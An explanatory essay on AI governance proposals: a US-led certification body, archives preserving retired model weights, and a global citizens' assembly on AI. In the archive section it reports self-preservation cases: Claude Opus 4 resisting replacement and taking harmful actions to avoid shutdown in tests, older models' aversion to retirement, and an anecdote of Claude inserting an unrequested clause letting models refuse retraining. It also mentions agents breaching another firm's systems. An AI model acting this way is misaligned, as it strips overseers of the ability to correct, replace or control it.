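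An American body could still be slow to set up. A president can issue an executive order within days, but a lasting institution needs money and legal powers from Congress. Amodei warns that Congress may take years to pass a law, and that AI could change completely in that time. Hassabis had hoped to launch his proposed body by the end of the year, but at the end of November Amodei was still proposing principles for legislation.

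### Who would the body serve?

The most common objection is regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the companies it is supposed to control. Axios notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated certification. Start-ups and open-source developers do not, so safety rules could protect the biggest companies from competition.

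All three plans try to answer this by covering only the most capable models, and Hassabis would also give open-source developers seats on the board. Exempting less capable models should protect most small companies for now. It would do less to protect the competitor that the leaders have most reason to fear, a start-up that is about to catch up with them.

Leniency may be a greater danger than excessive strictness. FINRA has thousands of member firms, so it can punish one without risking its budget. A body for frontier AI might depend on five or ten, and losing one could cost it a large part of its income. Those companies would also employ most of the experts it wanted to hire. Federal law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join FINRA, but a developer that disliked the tests could leave during the voluntary stage of Hassabis's plan.

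A government agency can have the same problem, as happened in aviation. Before two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, the Federal Aviation Administration had let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work. Foreign regulators had largely trusted the American approval. China grounded the aircraft two days before the United States did.

Under Anthropic's framework, the government could rate evaluators for rigour, assign them to developers at random, and pay them from a common fund. Evaluators could not have a financial interest in the developer they examined, and might have to wait before taking a job there. Random assignment seems especially valuable, because a developer that chooses its own auditor has an incentive to choose a lenient one. Hassabis's body could adopt all of these protections, and a law should also prevent members from withholding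 its fees.

The government could misuse the body too. A president could approve a friendly company's model quickly and delay a critic's. Amodei wants legal protection against favouritism, and Anthropic proposes giving developers a fast appeal to the courts. Trump's proposed board would lack both safeguards unless Congress added them.

### Other countries and China

The models approved by a US-led body would affect people everywhere, but only Americans could vote out the government leading it. A similar complaint was made on behalf of small states at the Bridgetown summit.

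Supporters can reply that other countries would keep their own laws. Members of Amodei's coalition would keep full authority over their own affairs, and Altman would include foreign governments in his forum. This reply is fairly convincing for Britain or the European Union, which can test models themselves or set conditions for selling in a large market. It is weaker for Kenya, which attended the G7 discussions but would depend on the forum for access to the best systems.

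The June order makes the offer of access less attractive. Foreign customers lost Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of a decision in Washington, and a member of Altman's forum might fear losing access too, even if it had followed every rule. A binding promise not to cut off members in good standing would help. Without one, other governments with a reason to join the forum would also have a reason to fund their own models.

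China is the hardest problem. According to ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety*, it wants a global organisation open to all countries, not one led by the United States. It has since founded its own in Shanghai. ITPro also doubts that foreign developers would submit to American approval. The only reward Hassabis offers them is access to the American market, which is worth little to a Chinese company that earns its money elsewhere. If that company publishes a model's weights, Americans can download the model whether or not it has passed a test.

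OpenAI's position on China has shifted as well. In May Lehane was willing to include China in a US-led body, but by the G7 summit in June he was describing a forum for democratic countries. Such a forum would be easier to create, but it would exclude China, whose agreement is the most needed for a speed limit.

An American body could still give the world some warning. If the most dangerous capabilities appear first in American models, its tests would reveal them before Chinese developers caught up, and banks and hospitals could use the time to strengthen their defences. The warning may be short, since Abecassis and colleagues reported a three-month gap for some open models.

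That figure also makes Amodei's speed limit difficult, because a wait of 60 to 90 days could use up much of a three-month lead if Chinese developers did not wait too. Amodei replies that slowing from an extremely fast pace to a somewhat fast one gives up little strategic advantage, and he would keep advanced chips away from China to protect the lead. Chip controls probably slow Chinese developers, but they also give Beijing a reason to see any American request for restraint as an attempt to hold China back, which makes the third step of his plan harder.

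## Archives that preserve AI models

An archive would keep AI models in a form that people could restart after the developer withdraws them. Developers often shut down old models within two or three years, and if they never published the weights, nobody outside the company can use those models again. Frontier AI does not appear to have such an archive yet. One company has promised to store its own models, a few proposals exist, and some facilities in the Arctic that store other things are precedents.

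### What an archive would keep

A model's weights cannot be used without the software that runs them. *From a Multilingual Streaming ASR Backbone to Kenyan-Language Systems* (2026), which describes speech-recognition models for three Kenyan languages, gives a small example of what else to save. The project stores each model as a single file containing the weights, the settings, and the tokenizer, which cuts text into pieces the model can process. That file is enough to restore the model if compatible software still exists. Continuing the training requires additional files, and checking the original results requires the test reports and the checksums, short codes that show whether a file has changed.

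*A Use Case Lens on Digital Cultural Heritage* (2025) adds the training data, the computing infrastructure, and software libraries such as PyTorch. For a commercial chatbot, an archive would also need the hidden instructions and safety filters that the company added to the model. Without them, a historian would be studying a different product from the one the public used.

A model can be published without being archived. *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026) looked at models that analyse maps and satellite images. Almost 97 per cent were on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, but only 1.6 per cent had a permanent archived copy. An owner can delete a GitHub page or make it private at any time.

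### Why people want to keep old models

Researchers need old models to check published results. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (Dong, Locatelli and colleagues, 2026) audited 74,029 papers on language technology. Nearly half of those published since 2023 used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Of the papers that used these closed models, 34 per cent used at least one that the companies had shut down by June 2026. For 1,348 papers, all the closed models they used from these companies were gone. An archive would solve only part of this problem, because just 14 per cent of the mentions of closed models gave the exact version. If an archive held several versions of GPT-4, researchers often would not know which one a paper had used.

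Old models can also help investigators work out what caused an incident. After the breach at OpenAI and Hugging Face, investigators with the right model could have rerun it in a copy of the same network, changing one condition at a time to see whether the instructions or the weak security led to the breach. They would also have needed the agents' messages. Because OpenAI was still training some of the agents, investigators would have needed a copy from the right week, which an archive of released models would not contain.

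Historians also have an interest in preserving models. vale.rocks' *AI Model History is Being Lost* points out that the public can no longer use the model that launched ChatGPT in 2022, and that retiring a model also removes a source of bad publicity for its developer. In *After the repository*, the archivist Kilbride writes that his profession has "barely even begun to think about" preserving AI.

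A promise to keep a model's weights might also weaken its motive to avoid being shut down. In fictional tests, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 argued against its own replacement, and when the testers left it no other options, it took harmful actions to avoid shutdown. Haggstrom rejects this argument for preservation in *On model weight preservation*. He thinks that if people have to choose a policy to avoid provoking an AI, they should never have deployed it. That is a good reason not to build such a model, but it is less useful to a company that already has one. Still, Anthropic's announcement includes no experiment on whether the promise changes its models' behaviour.

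The other reason to preserve models is that they might have experiences or preferences that matter morally. *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment* (Starlight, 2026) reports that older Claude models are strongly averse to retirement and newer ones much less so. Starlight suspects that the newer models adapted to an unhealthy relationship with their developer. A simpler explanation is that developers trained them to talk about the subject differently. Either way, a model's statements about its retirement are weak evidence of whether it has interests. The case for storage rests more on its low cost and on the fact that deletion can't be undone if models turn out to matter.

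### What developers have promised

In November 2025, Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* to keep the weights of every model it had released to the public, and of every model it used significantly internally from then on. It will keep them for at least as long as the company exists. It will also interview each model before retirement, record any preferences about future models, and store the transcript with the weights. In a trial, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was mostly neutral about its retirement but asked for a standard interview process and more support for users who would miss it, both of which Anthropic then introduced.

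The commitment does not cover training data or unfinished versions. Anthropic did not promise to let anyone use the stored models, to act on the models' preferences, or to let outsiders check that the files exist. Its constitution for Claude, which describes the character and values it wants the model to have, later added an exception for extreme cases, such as a legal order to delete the weights. Anthropic also said there that it would try to find a way to preserve the weights even if the company ceased to exist.

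Anthropic went further with Claude Opus 3, the first model to complete its new retirement process. It retired the model on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to paying users of its chatbot and, on request, to developers, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. The company did not promise to do the same for other models, because the cost rises with each one it serves.

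No other leading developer appears to have made a similar promise. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page guarantees at least six months' notice before OpenAI retires a generally available model, with exceptions for safety and legal problems. This gives customers time to switch but does not oblige the company to keep the model. OpenAI had removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for all users by early April 2026, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI killed my favorite AI model*. In *Developer api/concern gpt-4*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer who did not want access to the weights asked whether the company had kept or deleted them.

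OpenAI may well keep its old weights privately, since they take up little space and could be useful in a lawsuit. But its policy matters more to researchers than Anthropic's. Dong and colleagues found OpenAI models in 95 per cent of the papers that used closed models, and Anthropic models in about 16 per cent.

### Access on request, or a register

In 2024, Johnson and Obradovich made the best-known proposal for retiring models. According to vale.rocks, they wanted the law to protect developers from penalties for keeping outdated models available. A developer could then start an old model on request, and the user would pay for computing and monitoring against misuse. They also suggested that a public body or another third party could host many companies' models more cheaply than each company could alone, and that developers could publish old weights.

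According to the essay, none of this is likely to happen, because developers gain nothing from helping a journalist expose an old model's faults, fees would shut out people without money, and demand would probably be too low to pay for a shared host.

The objection about demand seems too pessimistic. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, so loading it requires about 25 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. If each chip rents for $3 an hour, running the model costs $1,800 a day, and the host can switch it off between bookings. Most universities could afford a few days of that, though many independent researchers could not. The objection about incentives is stronger. Anthropic kept Opus 3 available voluntarily, but people loved that model. A company is much less likely to keep a model available if it embarrassed the company, so access to those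 models would probably require a law.

McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*, proposed something easier to set up, a national register that holds information about models and not the models themselves. A developer would have to register a frontier model before releasing it, and confirm or update the entry twice a year. The entry would include:

- the model's size, general design and functions
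- the computing power and data that went into training it
- the security protecting it
- the results of the developer's own tests
- how the developer monitors the model in use

A government would run the register and keep sensitive entries confidential. Developers would not need a licence or have to meet a minimum standard. Those that failed to comply would be fined a percentage of their annual turnover, but McKernon and colleagues rely mainly on customers for enforcement. Customers would have to check that any frontier model they used was on the register, so a foreign developer that ignored the fine would still lose business. This rule would do little about individuals who download a model and run it at home.

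A register alone cannot settle a dispute about what a model did. If a developer reported that its model had refused to help with cyberattacks, and a victim later claimed otherwise, an official could not tell from the register entry who was right. Somebody would have to run the model to find out. A register would work better with an archive that holds each model it lists.

### How to prove that the weights still exist

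A developer could delete an old model without anyone outside the company knowing. Under a scheme called proof of retention, outsiders could check that it still had the file without seeing what was in it:

1. The developer divides the file into small blocks and computes a fingerprint, a short code that would change if anyone altered a single block. It registers the fingerprint publicly.
2. An auditor visits the developer and confirms that the fingerprint belongs to the real model. Otherwise the developer could register a file of zeros and faithfully keep that.
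3. At regular intervals, a public source of random numbers selects some of the blocks.
4. The developer uses those blocks to compute a short mathematical proof and publishes it.
5. Anyone can check the proof against the fingerprint. The proof does not reveal the blocks, and no new copy of the model comes into existence.

The developer cannot predict which blocks it will need, so it has to keep them all. The chance of catching a loss is:

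chance of detection = 1 − (1 − share of blocks missing)^(number of blocks checked)

If 1 per cent of the blocks are missing, a check of 460 blocks will detect the loss about 99 per cent of the time. It would probably miss a single lost block, so the developer also stores some spare data that it can use to restore a few missing blocks, much as a CD player can correct for a scratch.

Cryptographers developed the necessary methods years ago, and the storage is cheap. A few terabytes in commercial cloud storage cost a few hundred dollars a year. At $333 a year:

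$333 × 30 years ≈ $10,000

This is less than 0.1 per cent of the cost of training any model that cost more than $10 million. It is 0.002 per cent of the cost of a leading training run in 2025, which Abecassis and colleagues put at about $500 million.

Staff would cost far more than storage. One security engineer paid $150,000 a year would cost $4.5 million over the same thirty years, or 450 times as much as storing one model. A shared archive could spread that salary across dozens of models, which is a good argument for having one.

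The auditor's visit is the difficult step because developers do not have to allow it. A fingerprint is of little use unless someone independent has matched it to the model that the public used. At Anthropic, the evaluators whom the company has admitted permanently could do this. Elsewhere, a government could include the fingerprint in the registration that McKernon and colleagues propose. Proof of retention also cannot protect a model from future loss. If a developer deletes the only copy, the public finds out afterward, when a proof fails to appear.

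### Vaults in the Arctic

Physical archives already exist for other kinds of records. The Arctic World Archive opened in 2017 in a disused coal mine on Svalbard, a group of Norwegian islands in the Arctic. Piql, the Norwegian company behind it, stores data on reels of photographic film that it expects to last for centuries. In July 2020 GitHub deposited a copy of its active public code there, which took up 21 terabytes on 186 reels. At that density, a two-terabyte AI model would fill about 18 reels.

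The cold helps the film last, and the archive does not need electricity to preserve it. Nobody can alter or steal film over the internet, and a model stored on film would survive a mistake or cyberattack that wiped out every online copy. Reading the film requires a light source, a lens and instructions for decoding the images. GitHub included a guide that people can read without a computer.

The Svalbard Treaty of 1920 gives Norway sovereignty over the islands but forbids their use for war. It also gives citizens of all member states, including the United States, Russia and China, an equal right of entry. That right would partly avoid the visa disputes that arise at the UN's headquarters, although most visitors travel through mainland Norway and may need a visa to do so.

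The Svalbard Global Seed Vault, which opened in 2008 and stores duplicates of seeds from collections around the world, shows how a remote archive can be useful. After war cut researchers off from their seed collection near Aleppo, Syria, they withdrew their duplicates in 2015 and grew new plants in Lebanon and Morocco. This worked because they still had the skill and land to grow the seeds. A model stored on film would likewise need engineers and a large computer elsewhere to run it. A remote archive also still faces some risks. In 2016, meltwater ran into the vault's entrance tunnel, though it did not reach the seeds.

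For most purposes, two or three encrypted copies in ordinary secure buildings in different countries would work as well as an Arctic vault in Svalbard, and would be faster to retrieve. Svalbard would mainly add a location that the public recognises and protection against a very large disaster.

### Archives of human values

Some archives are meant as messages to whoever comes later. Arch Mission Foundation's *The Billion Year Archive* describes an effort to place records of civilisation around the solar system. The organisation has put Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* trilogy into orbit around the Sun, in the glove compartment of a Tesla car, and sent a 30-million-page library to the Moon on a spacecraft that crashed there in 2019. An archive of human values would similarly preserve what people care about, in the hope that a future AI would take it into account.

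Developers can influence an AI by training it on a text. Anthropic trains Claude on its constitution and similar documents to shape the model's character, but acknowledges that its methods are imprecise and that parts of Claude's character will probably not match what these documents describe.

A small experiment described in *Ryan Lundqvist's Shortform* (2026) suggests that the wording of training documents can matter. Lundqvist used Claude Opus 5.5 to write documents for training a model to hold unusual beliefs about itself, including that it should accept correction from people. The method worked for the other beliefs, but the model never consented to retraining it found objectionable, however many documents it received. Lundqvist then discovered that Claude had added an unrequested clause saying that a model may decline to make a change it finds abhorrent. Lundqvist calls this account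 highly anecdotal. If it is right, whoever turns an archive's texts into training material could have more influence than the people who wrote those texts.

No comparable evidence suggests that a text would influence an AI merely because it was in a vault. A capable system might find and read the text without adopting the human values it describes. An archive would be more likely to have an effect if it published its texts online, where developers collect training data, and persuaded developers to use them. Someone would still have to decide whose values to include. The vault could at least keep an unaltered original, so that people could check whether a developer had changed the text.

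### Theft, ownership and access

Haggstrom makes the main argument against keeping every model. He imagines that Anthropic releases a model and later discovers that it is extremely good at designing biological weapons. He argues that the company should then be able to shut the model down at once. If it kept the weights, a thief might steal them, or an AI might copy them out. He concludes that Anthropic should not have promised to keep every model.

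The promise needs an exception for such a model, and the one in the constitution might already cover it. But deletion would destroy the best evidence of how the model became dangerous. A reader of Haggstrom's essay suggested keeping such weights for a limited time in a secure building with no internet connection, where safety researchers could study them before deleting them. That seems sensible if the building is secure enough. How long to keep the weights would depend on the danger. A model's knowledge of software flaws becomes less dangerous as people fix the flaws, while instructions for making a virus can remain dangerous for decades.

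A shared archive would be a tempting target, since one theft could yield several companies' models. It would need security at least as good as the developers' own. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* page says the company's framework for complying with SB 53, a California safety law, covers how it protects model weights. An outside archive should have to meet the same requirements.

Developers would also worry about trade secrets, because an old model can reveal methods that its successors still use. They could deposit encrypted files and hand over the keys after a fixed period, much as governments release secret papers after twenty or thirty years. Most commercial secrets in AI would probably be worthless after five years.

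Copyright law may prevent an archive from keeping some models. In November 2025 a court in London ruled that the weights of an image generator were not an infringing copy of the pictures used to train it. A week later a court in Munich ruled that song lyrics memorised by OpenAI's models counted as copies. If higher courts uphold both rulings, an archive might hold a model legally in Britain but not in Germany. Storing training data is riskier. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion and destroy its files of pirated books. An archive could keep a detailed list of such data, but probably not the data itself. Courts and regulators can also order a company to delete a model, as the US Federal Trade Commission did in 2021 with Everalbum, a photo app that had trained facial recognition on its users' pictures.

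If a developer promises to preserve its models only for as long as the company exists, bankruptcy would end that promise. The weights would be among the company's most valuable assets, and creditors would want to sell them. When the genetic-testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in 2025, its customers' DNA data was part of the sale. A buyer of old AI models could delete them, release them or start using them again. Escrow, long used in the software industry, is a partial solution. A third party holds a copy of the code and gives it to customers if the supplier fails. A foundation could hold model weights in the same way, under a contract signed while the developer was still solvent. Unlike proof of retention, escrow would protect a model if the developer collapsed, but it would also require an extra copy of the weights.

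Today's chips and the software written for them will not last. Future engineers could probably rewrite the software, because running a model is mostly well-understood arithmetic, but small differences in rounding can change the model's answers. An archive should therefore save a set of questions with each model's original answers, and restart the model occasionally to compare its new answers with the old ones. In the comments on *Anthropic commits to model weight preservation*, one reader proposed occasional restarts for the models' sake, and another expected the computing to cost very little unless the old software was hard to install. Regular restarts would reveal installation problems while people who know the software can still fix them.

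The archive would also need rules about who may open it. At the seed vault, only the institution that deposited the seeds can withdraw them. For AI models, the same rule would let a developer refuse to release evidence against itself. It would be better to split the key among, say, the developer, the archive, a government safety institute, a court and a scientific academy, and require any three of them to unlock a model. Investigators could then get access without the developer's consent, and no government could take the weights on its own. The archive would have to publish its grounds for access in advance, because requests to investigate an incident, conduct a historical study or revive a model for the model's own sake call for different decisions.

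### What an archive could do for governance

An archive could make developers more honest. A company that tests a model before release knows much more about the results than any regulator does. If a court could restart the same model five years later and repeat the tests, the company would take a greater risk by hiding a bad result. This would work even if courts rarely used the power, as long as the model, the test records and the surrounding software had survived.

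An archive could also supply models to other institutions. The UN's scientific panel could compare several generations of models without relying on companies' descriptions of them, and a safety-research laboratory could test new methods on old models whose faults people already understood.

An archive acts after a developer has built a model and usually after the public has used it. It cannot stop a dangerous training run, which is a job for inspectors. It also cannot decide whether a release is acceptable or recall a model whose weights are already public.

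An archive would also do little to help enforce a ban, because proof of retention can show only that at least one copy of a model exists. No similar method can show that every copy is gone. If governments agreed to destroy a dangerous model, they could watch the archive delete its copy but would still have to trust that nobody had kept another.

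## A global citizens' assembly on AI

Supporters of a global citizens' assembly on AI want about a hundred people from around the world, chosen by lottery, to consider how much danger everyone should accept from AI in return for its benefits. Experts can estimate how likely an AI system is to cause a disaster, but they have no special authority to answer that question for everyone else. In June 2023, Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, and two co-authors complained in Fortune that Sam Altman and Gary Marcus had both just asked Congress for an AI regulator without mentioning the public. Global assemblies have since met on climate change and food, but apparently not yet on AI.

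### How an assembly works

Choosing members by lottery is called sortition, and organisers usually do it in two stages. They invite a large number of people at random, then draw the members from those who volunteer, so that the group matches the population in age, sex, education and region. The second draw corrects for differences between the volunteers and the population. If 60 per cent of the volunteers have degrees but only 30 per cent of the population does, the organisers fill 30 per cent of the seats with graduates. They sometimes balance opinions in the same way, so that the group includes sceptics.

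Organisers usually pay members for their time. Members read briefing papers, question experts, and discuss the subject in small groups, each with a facilitator who stops a few confident people from doing all the talking. They then draft and vote on recommendations. *Deliberative Muscles & AI* (Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues, 2026) counts more than 1,000 citizens' assemblies and similar processes worldwide. It cites evidence that they reduce polarisation and build trust, but also calls them slow, expensive, labour-intensive and hard to scale.

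Recommendations from citizens' assemblies are rarely binding. Ireland's assembly on abortion is the usual example of a success, but even its members could only advise. Parliament called the referendum in which voters changed the constitution in 2018.

### The 2021 Global Assembly

The first global assembly met online for 68 hours over 11 weeks in late 2021, around the UN climate summit in Glasgow. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2023), a computer used NASA data on population density to pick 100 points on the map. Local organisations near each point recruited four to six candidates, and a second lottery chose one member per point from a pool of 675.

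The members closely resembled the world's population. Half were women, and 32 had left school before the age of twelve or had never gone. But *Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis* (Curato, Chalaye and colleagues, 2023) found that the selection was less random than it looked. Recruiters were supposed to avoid people they knew, but some chose friends or colleagues because of pandemic lockdowns or because it was dangerous to approach strangers in the street. Taking part was much harder for some members than for others. One woman in South America rode 12 kilometres by motorbike to meet her translator, then rode back for a night shift in a restaurant kitchen. Even so, 98 of the 100 members finished, according to the Global Assembly's facilitation guide. The sessions needed a support team of more than fifty, or about one person for every two members, which partly explains why such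 assemblies are expensive.

The members wrote a People's Declaration, and António Guterres praised the assembly, but no government formally endorsed the declaration. *Analysing the Global Assembly's influence* (Conway-Lamb, Chalaye and colleagues, 2025) attributes this partly to the organisers' wish to stay independent. The organisers did not seek formal backing from the UN climate body, so nobody had promised to respond. They also released the declaration on the first day of the summit, when much of the negotiating was already over. About 70 per cent of the members surveyed at the start expected the assembly to make at least a considerable difference, but only a little over half did after the summit.

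An assembly on AI would face the same choice between independence and influence. A government or company that sponsors an assembly can promise to act on the results, but it may want to choose the question. A sponsor could instead promise in advance to answer every recommendation in public, and let others choose the question and the experts.

Campaigners launched a permanent Global Citizens' Assembly in September 2024 with support from Brazil, Ireland, Vanuatu and others. In *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, Patel and Wilson (2025) expected it to start on AI in early 2026, but it took up climate first. In November 2025 Brazil, as chair of that year's climate summit, started a "Citizens' Track" to connect local assemblies to the global one (PR Newswire, *COP30 Presidency launches Citizens' Track to bring people's voices into climate decision-making*,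 2025). The 2026 assembly's 105 members, from more than 60 countries, agreed on 22 calls to action about food and climate (Global Citizens' Assembly, *Global assemblies*). A separate campaign, Citizens' Track on AI, is calling for the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance to include citizens.

### Advice or binding rules

*Global Citizen Deliberation on Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 report by Davies for the non-profit Connected by Data, sets out five ways to involve the world's public. The last column of the table gives the difficulty each seems most likely to face.

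| Option | What citizens would do | Likely difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Review of AI summits and scientific reports | Respond to what officials and scientists have produced | Officials would set the agenda |
| Independent global assembly | Deliberate on AI alone, as a balanced group | Nobody would have to reply, as in 2021 |
| Distributed dialogues | Hold separate discussions in many countries | Someone would have to combine very different results |
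| Online collective intelligence | Submit and rate ideas in large numbers | People without internet access would be missing |
| AI as a topic in other assemblies | Discuss AI in hospitals, say, as part of an assembly on health | Frontier AI might never come up |

All five would produce advice. The first would be the easiest to start, since the UN's scientific panel already publishes a report each year that citizens could review. The timetable would have to change, though, because an assembly needs weeks to review the report, and in 2026 the panel published it five days before the Dialogue opened.

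One Project, a non-profit co-founded by the technology entrepreneur Justin Rosenstein, wants a citizens' assembly with binding decisions. Its paper *How to Make AI Serve the Public* proposes that citizens chosen by lot set goals and red lines for a Global AI Assembly, or GAIA. A technical body accountable to them would turn these into enforceable standards. Existing governments would do most of the enforcing by controlling chips, passing laws and attaching conditions to subsidies. The public would also own enough of the largest AI companies to influence them from inside, and would receive a share of the wealth that AI creates.

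One Project models GAIA on the IAEA, but the IAEA's authority comes from treaties whose obligations governments knew when they signed. A government joining GAIA would have to promise to enforce rules that the assembly had not yet written. Governments rarely give even a national citizens' assembly that much power. The recommendations of France's climate convention were not binding, although One Project describes them that way. President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass them on "without filter", but his government and parliament dropped or weakened many of them.

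One Project says GAIA could work without China, as long as the democracies that control the chip supply cooperated. But a worldwide lottery would then give about a sixth of the seats to people in China, whose government had not agreed to obey the result. Limiting the lottery to participating countries would avoid this, but the assembly would no longer represent the whole world.

### A hundred seats for eight billion people

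If organisers draw 100 members in proportion to population, the number of seats a country can expect is:

expected seats = 100 × country's population ÷ world population

One seat represents roughly 82 million people, so India and China would each expect 17 or 18 seats and the United States about four. Only about twenty countries have at least 82 million people, so most would expect less than one seat. In 2021 the lottery gave 18 seats each to China and India and five to the United States. Members came from 49 countries. Germany got a seat, while Japan, Mexico and Vietnam, which have more people, got none.

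The chance that a country gets at least one seat is:

1 − (1 − share of world population)^100

Britain, with 0.86 per cent of the world's people, would have about a 58 per cent chance of having at least one member. Barbados, whose prime minister co-hosted the UN's summit on AI safety, would have a chance of about a third of one per cent. If the assembly met every year, Barbados could expect a member about once in three centuries.

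A global citizens' assembly is in one respect fairer than any other institution in the field, because a villager in Bihar has the same chance of a seat as a programmer in California. Under Forethought's plan for an international laboratory, by contrast, India would have less than 1 per cent of the shares. However, the assembly would have only four members from the United States, too few to represent the country. If Americans were evenly divided on a question, all four would be on the same side one time in eight. The whole assembly is also a small sample, with a margin of error of about ten points either way, so a vote of 55 to 45 would be weak evidence of what the world's population would have decided after the same discussions.

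The United States has most of the leading developers and computing power, so its compliance would matter most. The Trump administration, which was wary even of the UN's purely advisory panel, would surely reject binding rules from an assembly with four times as many Chinese members as American ones. Supporters can answer that members speak for themselves, not their governments, but people in authoritarian states may not feel free to criticise those governments. Curato and colleagues report that recruiters in such states found it hard to approach people at random about a political event.

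Organisers could give Americans extra seats, but that would abandon the principle that everyone counts equally. It would be better to hold national assemblies in the United States and China on the same question at the same time. If a hundred Americans reached the same conclusion as the global group, Congress would find it harder to dismiss that conclusion as foreign interference. Americans may be open to this. One Project cites a poll in which 66 per cent of them supported citizen panels that help to set AI rules.

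### What happened when people deliberated on AI

A deliberative poll measures how people's opinions change by asking a sample the same questions before and after they learn about a subject and discuss it. Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology* page describes one on three government uses of AI: deciding where to settle refugees, moving people from welfare into work, and granting parole. Participants became more supportive of these uses overall as they learned more about them. Campaigners who hope that an assembly would slow AI down may therefore be disappointed, though people may feel differently about superintelligence than about these government uses.

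vTaiwan, a Taiwanese project for online public deliberation, tested how far people agree. In a 2023 exercise on the global agenda for AI, 307 of 389 statements, or 79 per cent, won the support of at least 70 per cent of participants. When a group of young people discussed regional and cultural differences, only two statements out of 51 did. The groups and statements were different, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. They do suggest that an assembly would agree on broad priorities much more easily than on questions where cultures conflict.

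Companies have sponsored most of the largest exercises, and have done little with the results. Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, describes several of them:

- In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, gathered principles for an AI model from about 1,000 Americans. A test model trained on these principles was less biased in some areas than one trained on the company's own.
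- OpenAI chose ten teams from nearly 1,000 applicants the same year to try out ways of consulting the public. Landemore, who advised the programme, says it never came close to what OpenAI's reach could support.
- Meta brought together nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries in 2022 to discuss harassment in virtual reality. It later held two forums on generative AI, each with more than 1,000 people.

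Anthropic adopted one of the public's principles, on respect for disability rights, for its Claude 3 models. But a small internal team wrote the much longer constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026, with help from some outside experts and the model itself. None of the three companies had committed to following what the public said.

### What an assembly could decide

The most common objection is that AI is too technical for people chosen at random. Xiyue (2026) answers this in *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* by separating four jobs. Xiyue argues that assemblies are well suited to deciding what a society values and how much risk it will accept, and to judging afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. They should not diagnose technical incidents, which takes speed, specialist knowledge and sometimes information that is dangerous to share.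 They also should not choose the response to an emergency, though they can set limits beforehand on what officials may do.

The 2026 breach at OpenAI and Hugging Face shows how this division could work. An assembly held a year earlier might have decided that a company must disconnect any agent that breaks into another firm's systems, even if that set back its research. Engineers would have traced the cause of the breach. A later assembly could then have judged whether OpenAI had acted quickly and told the public enough. It would have needed a reliable account of events, but much of the evidence belonged to the company under review. Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised outside evaluators permanent access, and these evaluators could supply such an account.

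Values and facts are also harder to separate than Xiyue's scheme implies. How much risk people will accept from a new model depends on how large they think the risk is, and experts disagree widely about that. Members would have to hear the disagreement directly rather than through a committee's summary.

The organisers of a global citizens' assembly have a lot of power. A committee of experts chose the question for the 2021 Global Assembly, according to the assembly's *The Core Assembly process* page. The committee also favoured measures possible within five years over more radical ideas, such as deliberately shrinking rich economies. Before the assembly, 32 of the 100 members had said that climate change was not a global crisis, but Curato and colleagues found that people rarely expressed such doubts in the discussions. Experts mostly spoke in recorded videos, so members had little chance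 to question them, and many treated the sessions as a class.

The same thing could easily happen with AI. If the organisers asked how the world should share the benefits of superintelligence, members who did not want anyone to build it would have no way to say so. The question should allow that answer. Developers and their critics should both help choose the experts, and members should be able to call their own witnesses.

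Slowness is a more serious problem. The 2021 assembly took five months from the location lottery to the last session, and Curato and colleagues thought even this was too rushed. AI could change a lot in that time. One Project replies that an assembly can produce a policy in weeks, which may be true once the members and materials are ready. On 23 September, the day of the Security Council's meeting on AI, Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, proposed that an assembly independent of companies and governments should control the speed of development. Because it would be too slow to judge each model separately, the assembly could set a standing rule, for example that no company may use a new model to build its successor until outside evaluators have tested it, and meet once a year to tighten or relax it.

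### Local assemblies

Claudia Chwalisz and the data-governance researcher Stefaan Verhulst would put more of the effort into local and regional bodies. According to their essay for DemocracyNext, the institute Chwalisz founded, AI affects places very differently, and people in one country may want something different from medical AI than people in another. They also think that trust grows when decision-makers are close by.

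This is convincing for decisions about how a community uses AI. Parents in one town can decide what they want from AI in their schools without consulting the rest of the world, and they will notice if the council ignores them. But a town has no influence over a model that a company trains on another continent, and that model can still harm it. Local assemblies therefore can't replace global rules on the most dangerous systems. One Project would have both, with each decision made as close as possible to the people it affects.

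Local groups could also keep up the pressure after a global assembly ends. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University argues that research on AI and democracy pays too much attention to lotteries and deliberation, and too little to the lasting publics that healthy democracy needs. Members of the 2021 assembly, for example, lived in 49 countries and met only online, and governments could ignore their declaration because hardly any voters had heard of it. Some members do continue the discussion afterward. Anna Mbabazi brought it to her village in Uganda after the food and climate assembly.

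### A constitution for AI

Landemore's most ambitious proposal is a global constitution for AI, which people would write in three stages. First, chatbots with up to a billion users each would ask people what they want AI to do and never do, and AI models would turn the answers into a draft within months. Smaller groups would then discuss and correct the draft online. Finally, national assemblies and referendums would lead to a global assembly, ideally under the UN, that could approve, change or replace the text. The constitution would have roughly the force of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. No court could enforce it, but governments and campaigners could cite it, and Landemore expects it to gain influence over decades.

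The first stage would be quick, but it would depend on the companies that the constitution was meant to restrain. They would reach only their own users, and their models would summarise the answers. Landemore cites an investigation by *The Economist* that compared 25 models with a survey of people in 88 countries and found that the models' values were less varied and often more extreme than the average respondent's. She suggests that several models could check one another, but a few companies would still control them all. Giving the original answers, without names, to an independent body that could repeat the analysis would be safer. Chwalisz and colleagues worry that when a model turns a group's discussion into a neat summary, people may no longer recognise the result as their own.

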